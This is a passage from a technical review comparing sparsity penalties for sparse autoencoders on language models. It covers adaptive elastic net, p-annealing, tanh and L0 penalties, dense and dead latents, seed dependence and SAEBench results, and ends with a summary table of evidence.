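where $D_{\mathrm{on}}$ and $D_{\mathrm{off}}$ contain the decoder directions of the active and inactive latents. The numerator measures the overlap between the two groups. The denominator is the smallest eigenvalue of the active latents' inner products. For two active latents it is 1 if their directions are orthogonal and 0.01 if their cosine is 0.99, which makes the constant 100 times larger for the same numerator.

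Their remedy, the adaptive elastic net (AEN), gives each latent its own L1 weight and adds a small penalty on squared activations. The weight is proportional to $\bar f_i^{-1/2}$, where $\bar f_i$ is a running average of the latent's activation over all inputs. Up to a constant factor, this weight is the slope of a square-root penalty on the average activation. AEN is therefore close to the nonconvex penalties, although each latent's weight depends on its past activations instead of its activation on the current input. Training starts with equal weights, because otherwise a latent that was inactive early on would get a high weight and never recover.

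Chaudhry and colleagues compared AEN with TopK on two language models. The SAEs had 4,096 latents for Pythia-70M and 131,072 for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Approximate L0 | Dead: TopK | Dead: AEN | Variance explained: TopK | Variance explained: AEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 90.4% | 85.4% |
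| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 58.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 65.6% | 46.9% |

AEN had fewer dead latents in all but the first row, but it explained less variance in every row. On Llama at an L0 of 128, it had about three times as many live latents as TopK but reconstructed much worse. The number of live latents is therefore a poor measure of quality on its own. TopK was also at a disadvantage because Chaudhry and colleagues trained it without the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead latents.

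Chaudhry and colleagues attribute AEN's more even use of latents to a stronger penalty on highly active latents. This explanation is doubtful, because the L1 weight in their formula falls as a latent's average activation rises. A latent that is active 100 times as often as another, and equally strongly, gets a tenth of the weight, which if anything favours dense latents. The penalty on squared activations does grow with the activation, but its coefficient on Llama is only $10^{-4}$.

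The small squared penalty may still matter for stability. Without it, the adaptive weights frequently collapsed when directions overlapped strongly, which is some evidence that concave weighting is fragile in an SAE with many similar latents. Chaudhry and colleagues also suspect that part of the inactivity on Llama is unrelated to optimisation, since 400 million training tokens may contain too few examples of very specialised features.

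### Aligned training and p-annealing

Brzozowski and Chung tested p-annealing on Pythia-160M with and without their aligned training. With annealing alone, the share of live latents levelled off at about 73%, leaving roughly 1,100 of the 4,096 latents dead. Adding aligned training reduced the dead share to nearly zero at every sparsity level.

Their standard ReLU SAEs of the same size had about 20% dead latents, so annealing may kill somewhat more latents than L1. This evidence is weak because the two figures come from separate comparisons. Annealed training also begins with an L1 phase, and latents that die in that phase usually stay dead after the power falls. Counting the live latents when the power starts to fall would show how many deaths the lower power causes.

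To keep the inner product of a latent's encoder row $e_i$ and decoder column $d_i$ at one, aligned training adjusts a free vector $v_i$ in place of the row and computes

$$e_i = v_i + \frac{1 - v_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert_2^2}\, d_i.$$

Adding an amount $t$ of the direction $d_i$ to the input then always raises the latent's encoder value by $t$.

The constraint rules out a problem Anthropic found in rarely active latents, whose encoders had no useful relation to their decoders. Brzozowski and Chung found that in ordinary SAEs, the inner product $e_i \cdot d_i$ clusters near 0 and near 1. Latents with a higher inner product were more likely to reappear in another SAE (correlation 0.65) and scored somewhat better on automated interpretability (correlation 0.32).

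Latents can still die under the constraint, because the encoder bias is unconstrained and could become negative enough to keep a latent off. The near-zero death rate is therefore an experimental result that may not hold for every penalty. Brzozowski and Chung tested the method with L1, p-annealing, TopK and BatchTopK, but not with tanh or logarithmic penalties.

Anthropic's pre-act loss and Farrell's frequency term directly address latent inactivity. Because dead latents strongly affected reconstruction in Farrell's ablations, comparisons of penalties should report how many latents died under each.

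### Anthropic's reassessment of dense latents

Dense latents were the reason why Anthropic dropped tanh in February 2024. Its June 2024 notes looked at them again, after other groups had reported large gains from gated and TopK SAEs. Anthropic trained both kinds alongside L1 SAEs and counted latents by how often they were active:

| SAE | L0 | Latents active on over 1% of inputs | Latents active on over 0.1% |
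|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, $k = 20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

Anthropic concluded that gated and TopK SAEs both have more dense latents than L1 SAEs. The gated SAE does have more latents that activate over 0.1% of the time, but it has slightly fewer that activate over 1% of the time, so removing shrinkage doesn't necessarily produce very dense latents.

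L0 equals the sum of the latents' activation frequencies, so the table also shows how much L1 relies on rare latents. Its 13 most frequent latents contribute at most 13 to the L0 of 38, and the next 347 contribute at most 3.5. More than half of all activations must therefore come from latents active on less than 0.1% of inputs.

To compare interpretability, Anthropic's researchers rated 100 latents by hand without knowing which SAE each came from. They scored each latent from 1 to 5 on how consistently it responded to one pattern and on how complex that pattern was. They did not see the weakest activations, which look different in gated and TopK SAEs and would have revealed the source. The ratings showed no discernible difference between the SAEs. In an automated test on 200 to 250 latents from each of four SAEs, gated and TopK latents scored as well as those of an L1 SAE with a much larger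 error.

Neither test provides much evidence about dense latents, because both sampled from all latents and very few are dense. Anthropic examined a TopK SAE with $k = 20$ and 256,000 latents in more detail. If 54 of those latents were active on more than 1% of inputs, as in the table, a random sample of 100 would have a 2% chance of including at least one.

Anthropic therefore inspected the densest latents separately. The results were positive with $k = 20$, but with $k = 100$, dozens of latents were active on more than a tenth of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. Anthropic concluded that reducing shrinkage commonly produces dense latents, but that they are a problem mainly at high L0. Since the new methods allow a lower L0 at the same error, tanh might have been less harmful than it first appeared, at least in large and very sparse SAEs. In the June notes, Anthropic did not test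 this by training new tanh SAEs.

### Why a saturating penalty might allow dense latents

In February 2024, Anthropic suggested that L1 may work partly because it penalizes strong activations. In the simplest version of this theory, L1 suppresses dense latents because they accumulate a large total gradient towards lower activations. A sufficiently strong tanh penalty should then eliminate dense latents too, but Anthropic found that raising the penalty did not eliminate them.

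The following argument, derived from the loss, may explain why. It is untested, and none of the studies cited here report it.

A latent that is active on a share $q$ of inputs and removes $z^2$ of squared error each time reduces the average error by $qz^2$. Under a fixed penalty $\lambda$ per active latent, it also adds $q\lambda$ to the average penalty. The frequency $q$ cancels, so the latent still lowers the total loss only if $z^2 > \lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ therefore removes the latents that reduce error least per activation, however often they are active. It cannot remove a dense latent with a large $z^2$ without also removing every latent with a smaller one.

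This explains why raising the tanh penalty failed, but not why L1 does better. For an isolated latent, frequency also cancels under L1. The two penalties differ here only when rarer latents can take over the dense latent's contribution.

Suppose a dense latent has an activation of 5, while 20 specific latents each have an activation of 3, all in orthogonal directions. The SAE can drop the dense latent by tilting each specific direction slightly towards the dense one, which raises each specific activation from 3 to 3.01. Ignoring shrinkage, the sum of the activations falls from 65 to 60.2, which reduces an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 1 by 4.8. A tanh penalty with the same threshold has $\lambda = 0.5$ and falls by only 0.5, because one fewer latent is active.

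The tilted directions reconstruct perfectly when the dense component and the number of active latents have these values, but introduce some error on other inputs. In this example, the additional error can be almost ten times as large under L1 as under tanh before it becomes better to keep the dense latent. Replacing the dense latent reduces the L1 penalty by an amount that grows with the latent's strength, but always reduces the tanh penalty by one $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ increases the tanh reduction but also removes some of the specific latents that could replace the dense one.

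This supports a more specific version of Anthropic's theory, in which penalizing strong activations encourages the SAE to spread a common component over rarer latents. It also fits the low count for the gated SAE, which has an L1 penalty on its gate values. But the table has only one run per setting, and the runs differ in L0.

By the same argument, fewer dense latents may not always be an improvement. In the example, the dense component has moved into the directions of 20 unrelated latents, where it is harder to notice.

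### Penalizing high frequencies

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed the L0 penalty in JumpReLU SAEs to discourage dense latents. They observe that L0 depends only on the average frequency. Two latents that are each active on 10% of tokens count the same as one at 19.9% and one at 0.1%. Their penalty adds a term that is quadratic in the frequency $q_i$ of each latent:

$$\lambda \sum_i q_i\Big(1 + \frac{q_i}{q_0}\Big).$$

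$q_0$ sets the frequency at which the second term becomes important. The penalty for one more activation is proportional to $1 + 2q_i/q_0$. For example, if $q_0$ is 10%, this penalty is 11 times its value without the second term for a latent active on half of all tokens, and 1.02 times for one active on 0.1%. The dense latent must contribute about 3.3 times as much length per activation to be worth keeping.

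Smith and colleagues keep the linear term because a purely quadratic penalty penalizes rare latents too little. At a fixed mean frequency, minimizing the quadratic penalty alone would minimize the variance of the frequencies, leaving the SAE with neither very frequent nor very rare latents.

They trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely removed the dense latents and barely affected the rest of the frequency distribution. Reconstruction at equal L0 was slightly worse than with the ordinary L0 penalty but still compared well with TopK and gated SAEs.

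To measure interpretability, Smith and colleagues weighted each latent's automated score by how often the latent activated. Without this weighting, an SAE could score well by having many latents for specific word pairs and a few dense, uninterpretable ones that do most of the reconstruction. The quadratic penalty tended to do better than ordinary JumpReLU on the weighted measure, although gated SAEs scored best at low L0. Unweighted averages showed no clear pattern. The scores rose with L0 beyond a certain point, which Smith and colleagues could not explain.

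They are unsure whether the method is an improvement. The penalty might split one uninterpretable dense latent into several uninterpretable rarer ones, much as L1 might spread a dense component over other latents. They did not test steering or probing with the new SAEs or combine the penalty with Anthropic's tanh recipe.

### Dense latents as real features

Some dense latents may be correct descriptions of the model rather than training failures. Sun and Stolfo (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense latents tend to come in pairs with opposite decoder directions. A ReLU latent can represent only positive amounts, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs two latents. If the quantity is rarely zero and takes both signs equally often, each latent must be active on about half of all tokens for the pair to represent it fully.

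Sun and Stolfo also removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the model's activations and trained new SAEs on what remained. The new SAEs developed few dense latents. This suggests that the activations themselves contain a dense component, because if density were only a by-product of training, the new SAEs should have developed dense latents in other directions.

The experiment alone does not show that the language model uses this component. Sun and Stolfo provide separate evidence by identifying functions for some dense latents. Several track position in the text, and others signal parts of speech, help regulate the uncertainty of the model's predictions, or promote words that start with a particular letter. Farrell's dense latents, which appeared under a concave penalty and often responded to position, fit this account.

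Individual dense latents may be arbitrary even if the dense component is real. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs trained from different random seeds agree on the subspace of dense latents but not on the latents themselves. A single dense latent may reflect only one of many equally good ways to divide up the subspace, so inspecting it alone may reveal little. It seems unjustified to remove all dense latents or to accept them all, and the number of dense latents is a weak argument against a penalty.

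### Dependence on the random seed

Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often learn different latents. Delisle and Tan found that the latents that most affect the language model's predictions can be the least consistent between runs. They ranked latents by how much the model's cross-entropy rose when they set each one to zero. They counted a latent as shared if another run contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. For TopK SAEs on GPT-2, 47% of all latents were shared, but only about 6% of the top 50 were.

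The cause is a single direction with very large activations, which accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer. A TopK SAE can reconstruct it with one latent that points exactly along it, or with several that point partly in other directions, as long as the components in those other directions cancel. TopK limits only the number of active latents, so it penalizes neither solution within that limit, and different runs find different ones.

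An L1 penalty favours a latent aligned with the dominant direction. If two latents instead each point 60 degrees away from that direction, on opposite sides, their activations must add up to twice that of the aligned latent to produce the same output. Consistent with this, L1 SAEs on GPT-2 shared 100% of their top 50 latents, compared with 11% for gated SAEs, whose L1 penalty does not act on the output magnitudes.

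Delisle and Tan tested the explanation by adding an L1 penalty with coefficient $\beta$ on the gated SAE's output activations. They also applied its gradient to only some of the parameters:

| $\beta$ | Parameters that the added penalty trains | Top 50 shared | L0 | Unexplained variance outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 11% | 56.8 | 15.7% |
| 0.1 | all | 92% | 55.1 | 14.7% |
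| 0.3 | all | 98% | 59.9 | 14.6% |
| 0.1 | magnitude scale and bias only | 89% | 54.9 | 14.7% |
| 0.1 | shared encoder only | 10% | 55.0 | 14.8% |

The last two rows show that the gain in agreement comes from the parameters that determine magnitudes. The run with $\beta = 0.1$ on all parameters had both lower L0 and lower error than the original, which is the clearest evidence that agreement can improve without worse reconstruction. The additional penalty reintroduces some shrinkage, but for an isolated latent and an unhalved squared error, $\beta = 0.1$ would subtract only 0.05 from each activation.

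Agreement rose much less across the whole dictionary than among the most important latents, from 41% to 55% at $\beta = 0.3$. Without the additional penalty, gated SAEs shared 99% of the top 50 latents on Llama 3.1 8B but only 15% on Pythia-6.9B. Raising the gate's own coefficient from 7 to 8 increased the Pythia-6.9B figure to 77%. The jump from 11% to 98% should therefore not be taken as typical of gated SAEs.

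Delisle and Tan compared TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, gated and L1 SAEs. They did not test tanh or any other saturating penalty, logarithmic penalties, or power penalties with an exponent below one.

In theory, the best solution under a tanh penalty replaces two latents with one aligned latent, because this halves the penalty. But gradient descent may not find that solution. Turning both latents from 60 to 59 degrees from the aligned direction lowers an L1 penalty on their activations by 2.9% and a square-root penalty by 1.5%. When activations are large, it barely changes the tanh penalty. Tanh therefore provides almost no gradient towards the aligned solution until one of the latents is nearly off.

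One remedy that doesn't penalize magnitudes is to remove the dominant direction from the activations before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. On GPT-2, this raised agreement on the top 50 latents to 92% for gated SAEs and from about 12% to 67% for JumpReLU. It changes the data instead of the penalty, so researchers could also use it with tanh or p-annealing.

Aligned training also increases agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds. Brzozowski and Chung attribute this to the tie between encoder and decoder, which leaves training fewer ways to reach different solutions. They showed the improvement for ReLU and TopK SAEs, so the effect on the stability of annealed SAEs is unknown.

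## How the penalties compare with each other and with gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders

No published experiment appears to compare square-root, logarithmic, annealed and tanh penalties on the same data. Most of the evidence comes from separate comparisons with L1, which are hard to combine because the L1 baselines differ. For example, Farrell's baseline had thousands of dead latents, while Lu and colleagues' baseline already favoured a few strong latents over many weak ones. Only p-annealing has been broadly compared with newer architectures.

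### Gated and JumpReLU SAEs

Gated SAEs were the first remedy for shrinkage to be tested on several language models. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained gated and L1 SAEs on the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream of Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. They gave the L1 SAEs 50% more latents to equalize training compute. The gated SAEs still had the better frontier at every site, and at many sites they needed half as many active latents to recover the same loss. On Pythia-2.8B, as on GELU-1L, $\gamma$ was close to 1 for gated SAEs and lower for L1 SAEs.

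Overall shrinkage can explain only a small part of such gains. From the definition of $\gamma$, multiplying every reconstruction by $1/\gamma$ lowers the mean squared error by

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\gamma} - 1\Big)^2\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is 1.2% of the reconstruction's mean squared length, and at $\gamma = 0.98$ it is 0.04%. Correcting each latent separately can recover more, because weak latents lose a larger share of their activation. But on GELU-1L, even this separate correction accounted for only a small part of the improvement.

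An ablation supports the view that the rest comes from better directions. The gated SAE's auxiliary loss reconstructs the input from the L1-penalized gate values, using a frozen copy of the decoder. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let this loss train the decoder too, the frontier got worse, so L1 seems to harm the decoder directions when it can influence them. The frozen copy prevents this in a gated SAE. A nonconvex penalty on a ReLU SAE can reduce its influence on the decoder only by being nearly flat at typical activations.

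Better reconstruction did not clearly make the latents easier to interpret. In a blinded study of 342 latents, raters scored gated latents 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

Three months later, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU SAEs trained with an L0 penalty to gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. All had 131,000 latents, and the comparison covered three sites at each of three layers. At equal L0, JumpReLU consistently reconstructed better than gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK. Shrinkage probably doesn't explain these differences. TopK has no penalty and an L0 penalty doesn't depend on activation magnitudes, so by the rescaling argument $\gamma = 1$ at convergence for both, as it is for gated SAEs.

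JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs. These latents made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary (fewer than 80). However, 80 such latents would contribute at least 8 to L0, so they can account for a noticeable share of the reconstruction.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) criticizes how the JumpReLU comparison matched sparsity. Setting a penalty coefficient does not fix L0 in advance, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the SAEs closest to each target L0. Some of the SAEs they compared directly still differed significantly in L0. This mismatch matters more for comparisons at a single setting than for frontier curves, which cover a range of L0. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data, addresses the problem by automatically adjusting the coefficient during training to reach a target L0.

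### Thresholding an L1 SAE after training

A simpler remedy is to train with a weak L1 penalty and delete the weakest activations afterwards. Gao and colleagues found that this sometimes reached the same sparsity more efficiently than training with a stronger L1 penalty.

In the one-latent problem, for example, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a cutoff at 0.9, a latent stays on when $z - 0.1 > 0.9$, or $z > 1$. This selects the same latents as $\lambda = 1$ without a cutoff, but an ideal activation of 3 becomes 2.9 instead of 2. A square-root penalty with the same threshold gives 2.84, so in this example there is less shrinkage with the cutoff.

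A nonconvex penalty should have to beat a thresholded L1 SAE at equal L0, because beating a plain L1 SAE may only show that deleting weak activations helps. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that this pruning might also close part of the gap between L1 and gated SAEs. Thresholding can't repair directions that training has already distorted, so a better penalty might still have an advantage if it distorts them less.

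### p-annealing in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of p-annealing in *SAEBench*, a benchmark with eight measures of SAE quality. They used seven methods to train over 200 SAEs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Target L0 values ranged from 20 to 640, though methods with a penalty could miss them somewhat.

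For the largest SAEs on Gemma 2 2B at an L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealed and L1. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most methods performed about equally well, but p-annealed and L1 SAEs were still worse. Annealing therefore improved on L1 but did not match the newer architectures. Likewise, in the board-game experiments, gated SAEs recovered more of the chess model's loss than annealed ones.

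The other tests ask whether the latents correspond to separate concepts:

| Test | What it measures | Result for p-annealed SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Whether specific latents take over from a general one | Better than L1 and gated |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions | Better than L1 |
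| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the latents for one class leaves classifiers for other classes intact | Better than L1 |
| RAVEL | Whether swapping latents changes one fact about a city or person without changing others | Better than L1 |

Every other method also beat L1 on these four tests, so that advantage is not specific to p-annealing. Matryoshka SAEs did best on most of the tests for separate concepts, though they ranked fifth on loss recovered. L1 SAEs with an L0 above 200 did best when a classifier could use only one latent, but scores on that test varied little.

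The advantage over gated SAEs on absorption is more specific. Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption with features such as "this word starts with S". They find the feature's direction $p$ with a linear probe and identify the main latents for it. When these latents fall short of the amount of $p$ in the model's activation, the absorption score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} f_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} f_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} f_i\, d_i \cdot p}.$$

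If the main latent supplies a quarter of the direction and a latent for one particular word supplies the rest, the score is 0.75.

The shape of the penalty may explain this. In the earlier example, merging a general and a specific feature into one latent lowered an L1 penalty by 1.76. With $p = 0.2$ and a coefficient that gives the same threshold, merging lowered the penalty by only 0.58. Gated SAEs keep the L1 penalty on their gate values, so their training may favor merging more strongly. The benchmark does not test this explanation.

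P-annealing's low rank on loss recovered may be partly due to its settings. The published settings omit the final power and the step at which annealing began. Karvonen and colleagues used the *dictionary_learning* library, whose default for annealed ReLU SAEs takes a root of the penalty and so keeps L1's overall pressure to shrink activations. The run also lasted about 244,000 steps, much longer than the board-game runs. If annealing began at the library's default step of 15,000, the L1 phase took up only 6% of training, compared with 27% in the board-game runs.

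The benchmark's code also computes $\gamma$, but the paper does not compare the methods on it, so the results do not show how much shrinkage remained. The ranks come from plots and text without printed scores, so the gap is hard to quantify. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same baseline SAEs, so it adds no independent test of p-annealing.

### Detecting illegal moves in OthelloGPT

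Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) ran a different kind of test in *From States to Dynamics*. They replaced one move in each Othello game with an illegal one and tried to detect it from the language model's activations without labels. Their detector measures how far the activation vector moves between consecutive turns, standardizes this distance against legal games at the same turn, and looks for a change around the suspected move. It works the same way on an SAE's latents.

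Cao and colleagues compared eight kinds of SAE with 8,192 latents, including p-annealed and gated-annealed ones. They started from a grid of 516 checkpoints and found each kind's best configuration on four measures, two of them board-game scores. They then selected the checkpoint of each kind with an L0 closest to the average for these eight configurations, which was 219. The selected checkpoints had L0 values between 184 and 260.

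The gated SAE scored highest, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the raw activations. Both annealed SAEs scored lower than the plain gated one, though their scores are shown only as bars in a chart, without exact values. Annealing the gate's penalty did not help on this test, but the test used only one checkpoint per method.

The test measures little about shrinkage, because multiplying all latents by the same factor also multiplies the usual distance and its spread, so the standardized distance doesn't change. The L0 is also unusually high. An SAE with one latent for the state of each square would need only 64 active latents, less than a third as many. Some methods may do better at another L0, since the target was an average of the eight best values.

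Even at matched L0, the SAEs differed in how well they represented the board, with F1 scores for reconstructing the position ranging from 0.46 to 0.94. The p-annealed, gated, gated-annealed, TopK and L1 SAEs came from the earlier board-game release, while Cao and colleagues trained the other three on differently scaled activations. Comparisons among the first five are therefore less confounded than comparisons between the two groups.

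### Tanh against an L0 penalty

No published experiment appears to compare tanh and L0 penalties on JumpReLU SAEs under otherwise identical conditions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested JumpReLU SAEs trained with the L0 penalty only against gated and TopK SAEs. Anthropic stated that JumpReLU with tanh modestly outperformed the alternatives but gave no figures.

Comparisons of transcoders do not fill the gap. Zhuo and colleagues compared their JumpReLU baseline, which has a quadratic L0 penalty, with TopK transcoders that also had 32,768 latents per layer:

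| Method | L0 | Variance unexplained | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU, quadratic L0 penalty | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% |
| TopK, separately in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% |
| TopK, across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% |

JumpReLU did worse despite having more active latents, so the mismatch in L0 cannot explain the result. Dead latents might explain it, since TopK had far more usable latents. To prevent deaths, TopK used the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, while JumpReLU used Anthropic's pre-act loss. Zhuo and colleagues also found that many JumpReLU latents died if L0 fell too quickly, and that the coefficient needed careful tuning. The comparison therefore varies the activation function, the penalty and the treatment of dead latents all at once.

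JumpReLU does not always produce so many dead latents. *SynthSAEBench* reports few on its synthetic data with an initial threshold of 1 and a straight-through window of width 1. Research groups choose such different windows and thresholds that a gap between two published JumpReLU results could easily come from these settings rather than the penalty.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared trained transcoders with the most active neurons of the original MLP. At an L0 between 10 and 100, Gemma Scope transcoders carried more of the computation in a traced circuit than these neurons did, as measured by replacement score, but TopK transcoders did not. The comparison did not isolate the sparsity method, so any difference in data, width or training could also have contributed.

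A direct test would replace only $\tanh(c f_i \lVert d_i\rVert_2)$ with a count of active latents, keep the JumpReLU encoder, the straight-through window, the pre-act loss and the ramp fixed, and compare the results at equal L0. It would also need to vary the initial threshold, which determines how closely tanh resembles a count.

### What a better frontier proves

Papers usually support a new penalty by showing better reconstruction at equal L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that this comparison can favour an SAE with the wrong directions. When L0 is too low, an SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing features that tend to occur together.

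For example, suppose two features, A and B, have orthogonal directions and strength 1, and the SAE can use only one latent per input. With correct directions, an input that contains both features leaves a squared error of 1, because the SAE misses one feature. Tilting the direction for B towards A by 32 degrees reduces the error on inputs with both features to 0.11, but raises the error on inputs with only B from 0 to 0.28. If the two kinds of input are equally common, the total error falls by 62%.

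If the SAE is allowed to use two latents when both features are present, the correct directions reconstruct every input perfectly. Tilting then only adds error on inputs that contain B alone.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same behaviour in trained SAEs. Their toy dataset had five features, with an average of two active at a time, and one common feature was correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the correct directions. They then started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It mixed the common feature into the other latents, so the mixing was caused by the reconstruction loss rather than a bad starting point. When the correlations were negative, the latents acquired negative components of the common feature instead.

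A larger dataset had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered all the features. At 18 it still learned many correct latents, but at 5 every latent mixed features together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the trained SAE at an L0 of 5 with a correct SAE, which had the true feature directions and the same L0 limit. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73 and the correct one 4.88, so the correct SAE would look worse on a plot of reconstruction against sparsity. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one.

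A nonconvex penalty's better frontier can come from less shrinkage, better selection or more effective mixing. Mixing is most plausible at low L0, which complicates the SAEBench ranking because the methods were most clearly separated below an L0 of 100. The correct L0 for a real language model is unknown, though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. The gap between p-annealed SAEs and the newer methods persisted up to an L0 of 500, so mixing at low L0 is unlikely to be its only cause.

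The penalty can also cause mixing when L0 is high enough. The following argument comes from the loss function and is untested. On an input with both A and B, the penalty shrinks A's activation and leaves some of A's direction in the error. Gradient descent can reduce this error by tilting B's direction towards A. For small angles, with both features at strength $g$, the best tilt in radians is roughly

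$$\theta \approx \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lambda\varphi'(g)}{g},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of inputs with B that also contain A. The second factor is the fraction by which the penalty shrinks the activation. More shrinkage therefore means more mixing.

With $\rho = 1/2$, strength 3 and the matched coefficients from the one-latent example, an exact calculation gives a tilt of about 18 degrees for L1, while the formula gives about 1.4 degrees for the logarithm and almost zero for tanh. Nonconvex penalties may therefore have an advantage that a frontier plot does not show, if the SAE can use enough latents. The smaller tilt would also explain part of the gain from better directions, which refitting the magnitudes of an L1 SAE cannot provide.

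In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs on the larger dataset with Anthropic's 2025 procedure. L0 stayed near the correct value of 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients, which is encouraging for tanh. A fixed penalty per active latent could produce this plateau. If every real feature reduces the error by much more than $\lambda$, moderate changes in $\lambda$ do not change which features are worth using. Features in a language model probably vary more continuously in strength, so the plateau may be less clear there.

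To find a suitable L0 without knowing the true features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso project a batch of inputs onto every decoder direction. They sort all the projections and use the value at position $n$ times the batch size as a score, where $n$ is well above the expected L0. If the latents are unmixed, most of them should be unrelated to any given input, so the score should be small. In the toy data, the score was lowest at the correct L0. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way coincided with the best performance in sparse probing, where a classifier may use only a few latents. The score depends only on the inputs and the decoder, so researchers could apply it to SAEs trained with any penalty.

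Reconstruction can also improve in ways that don't matter to the language model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear map on the output of the most active MLP neurons. Its squared error was much larger than that of transcoders, but it changed the model's predictions less. A comparison of penalties is therefore more convincing if it reports squared error together with the effect on predictions, the number of dead latents and a test of the directions.

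### The evidence for each penalty

The table also includes gated and TopK SAEs for comparison. "Calculated" means that the estimate comes from the one-latent problem or the rescaling argument.

| Method | Shrinkage | Frontier | Known failures | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Substantial; $\gamma$ below 1 | Worst of seven methods in SAEBench | Dead latents; wrong latents activated by shrinkage | Strong; several groups and models |
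| Square root | Reduced; norm ratio closer to 1 than with L1 | Better than L1 over most of the range, worse near an L0 of 15 | More rare latents; harder optimization at low L0 | Weak; one informal comparison on a small model |
| Logarithm | Small (calculated) | Mixed results against L1 | Sensitive to $\epsilon$ and activation scale; still allows absorption | Weak; L1 baseline was not standard |
| Fraction $f/(f+\epsilon)$ | Small for strong latents (calculated) | About half the L0 of L1 at similar error | Many dead latents without a separate frequency term; some dense latents | Weak; informal ablations |
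| p-annealing | Reduced about as much as in gated SAEs | Better than L1, below newer methods in SAEBench | Dead latents; effect of the schedule is untested | Moderate; board games and SAEBench agree on the frontier |
| Tanh | Almost none for strong latents (calculated) | Much better than L1 in Anthropic's 2024 trial | Dense latents; little gradient on strong activations | Moderate against L1; no controlled test against L0 |
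| L0 with straight-through gradients | None at convergence (calculated) | Better than gated and at least equal to TopK on Gemma 2 9B; third in SAEBench | Some dense latents; many dead latents in one transcoder | Strong for the frontier |
| Gated, with L1 on the gate | $\gamma$ close to 1 | Better than L1, usually below JumpReLU and TopK | More training compute; latents can vary between seeds | Strong; several models and sites |
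| TopK, no penalty | No average rise in magnitudes after refitting | Second in SAEBench, behind its BatchTopK variant | Dense latents at high L0; latents can vary between seeds | Strong; several groups and models |
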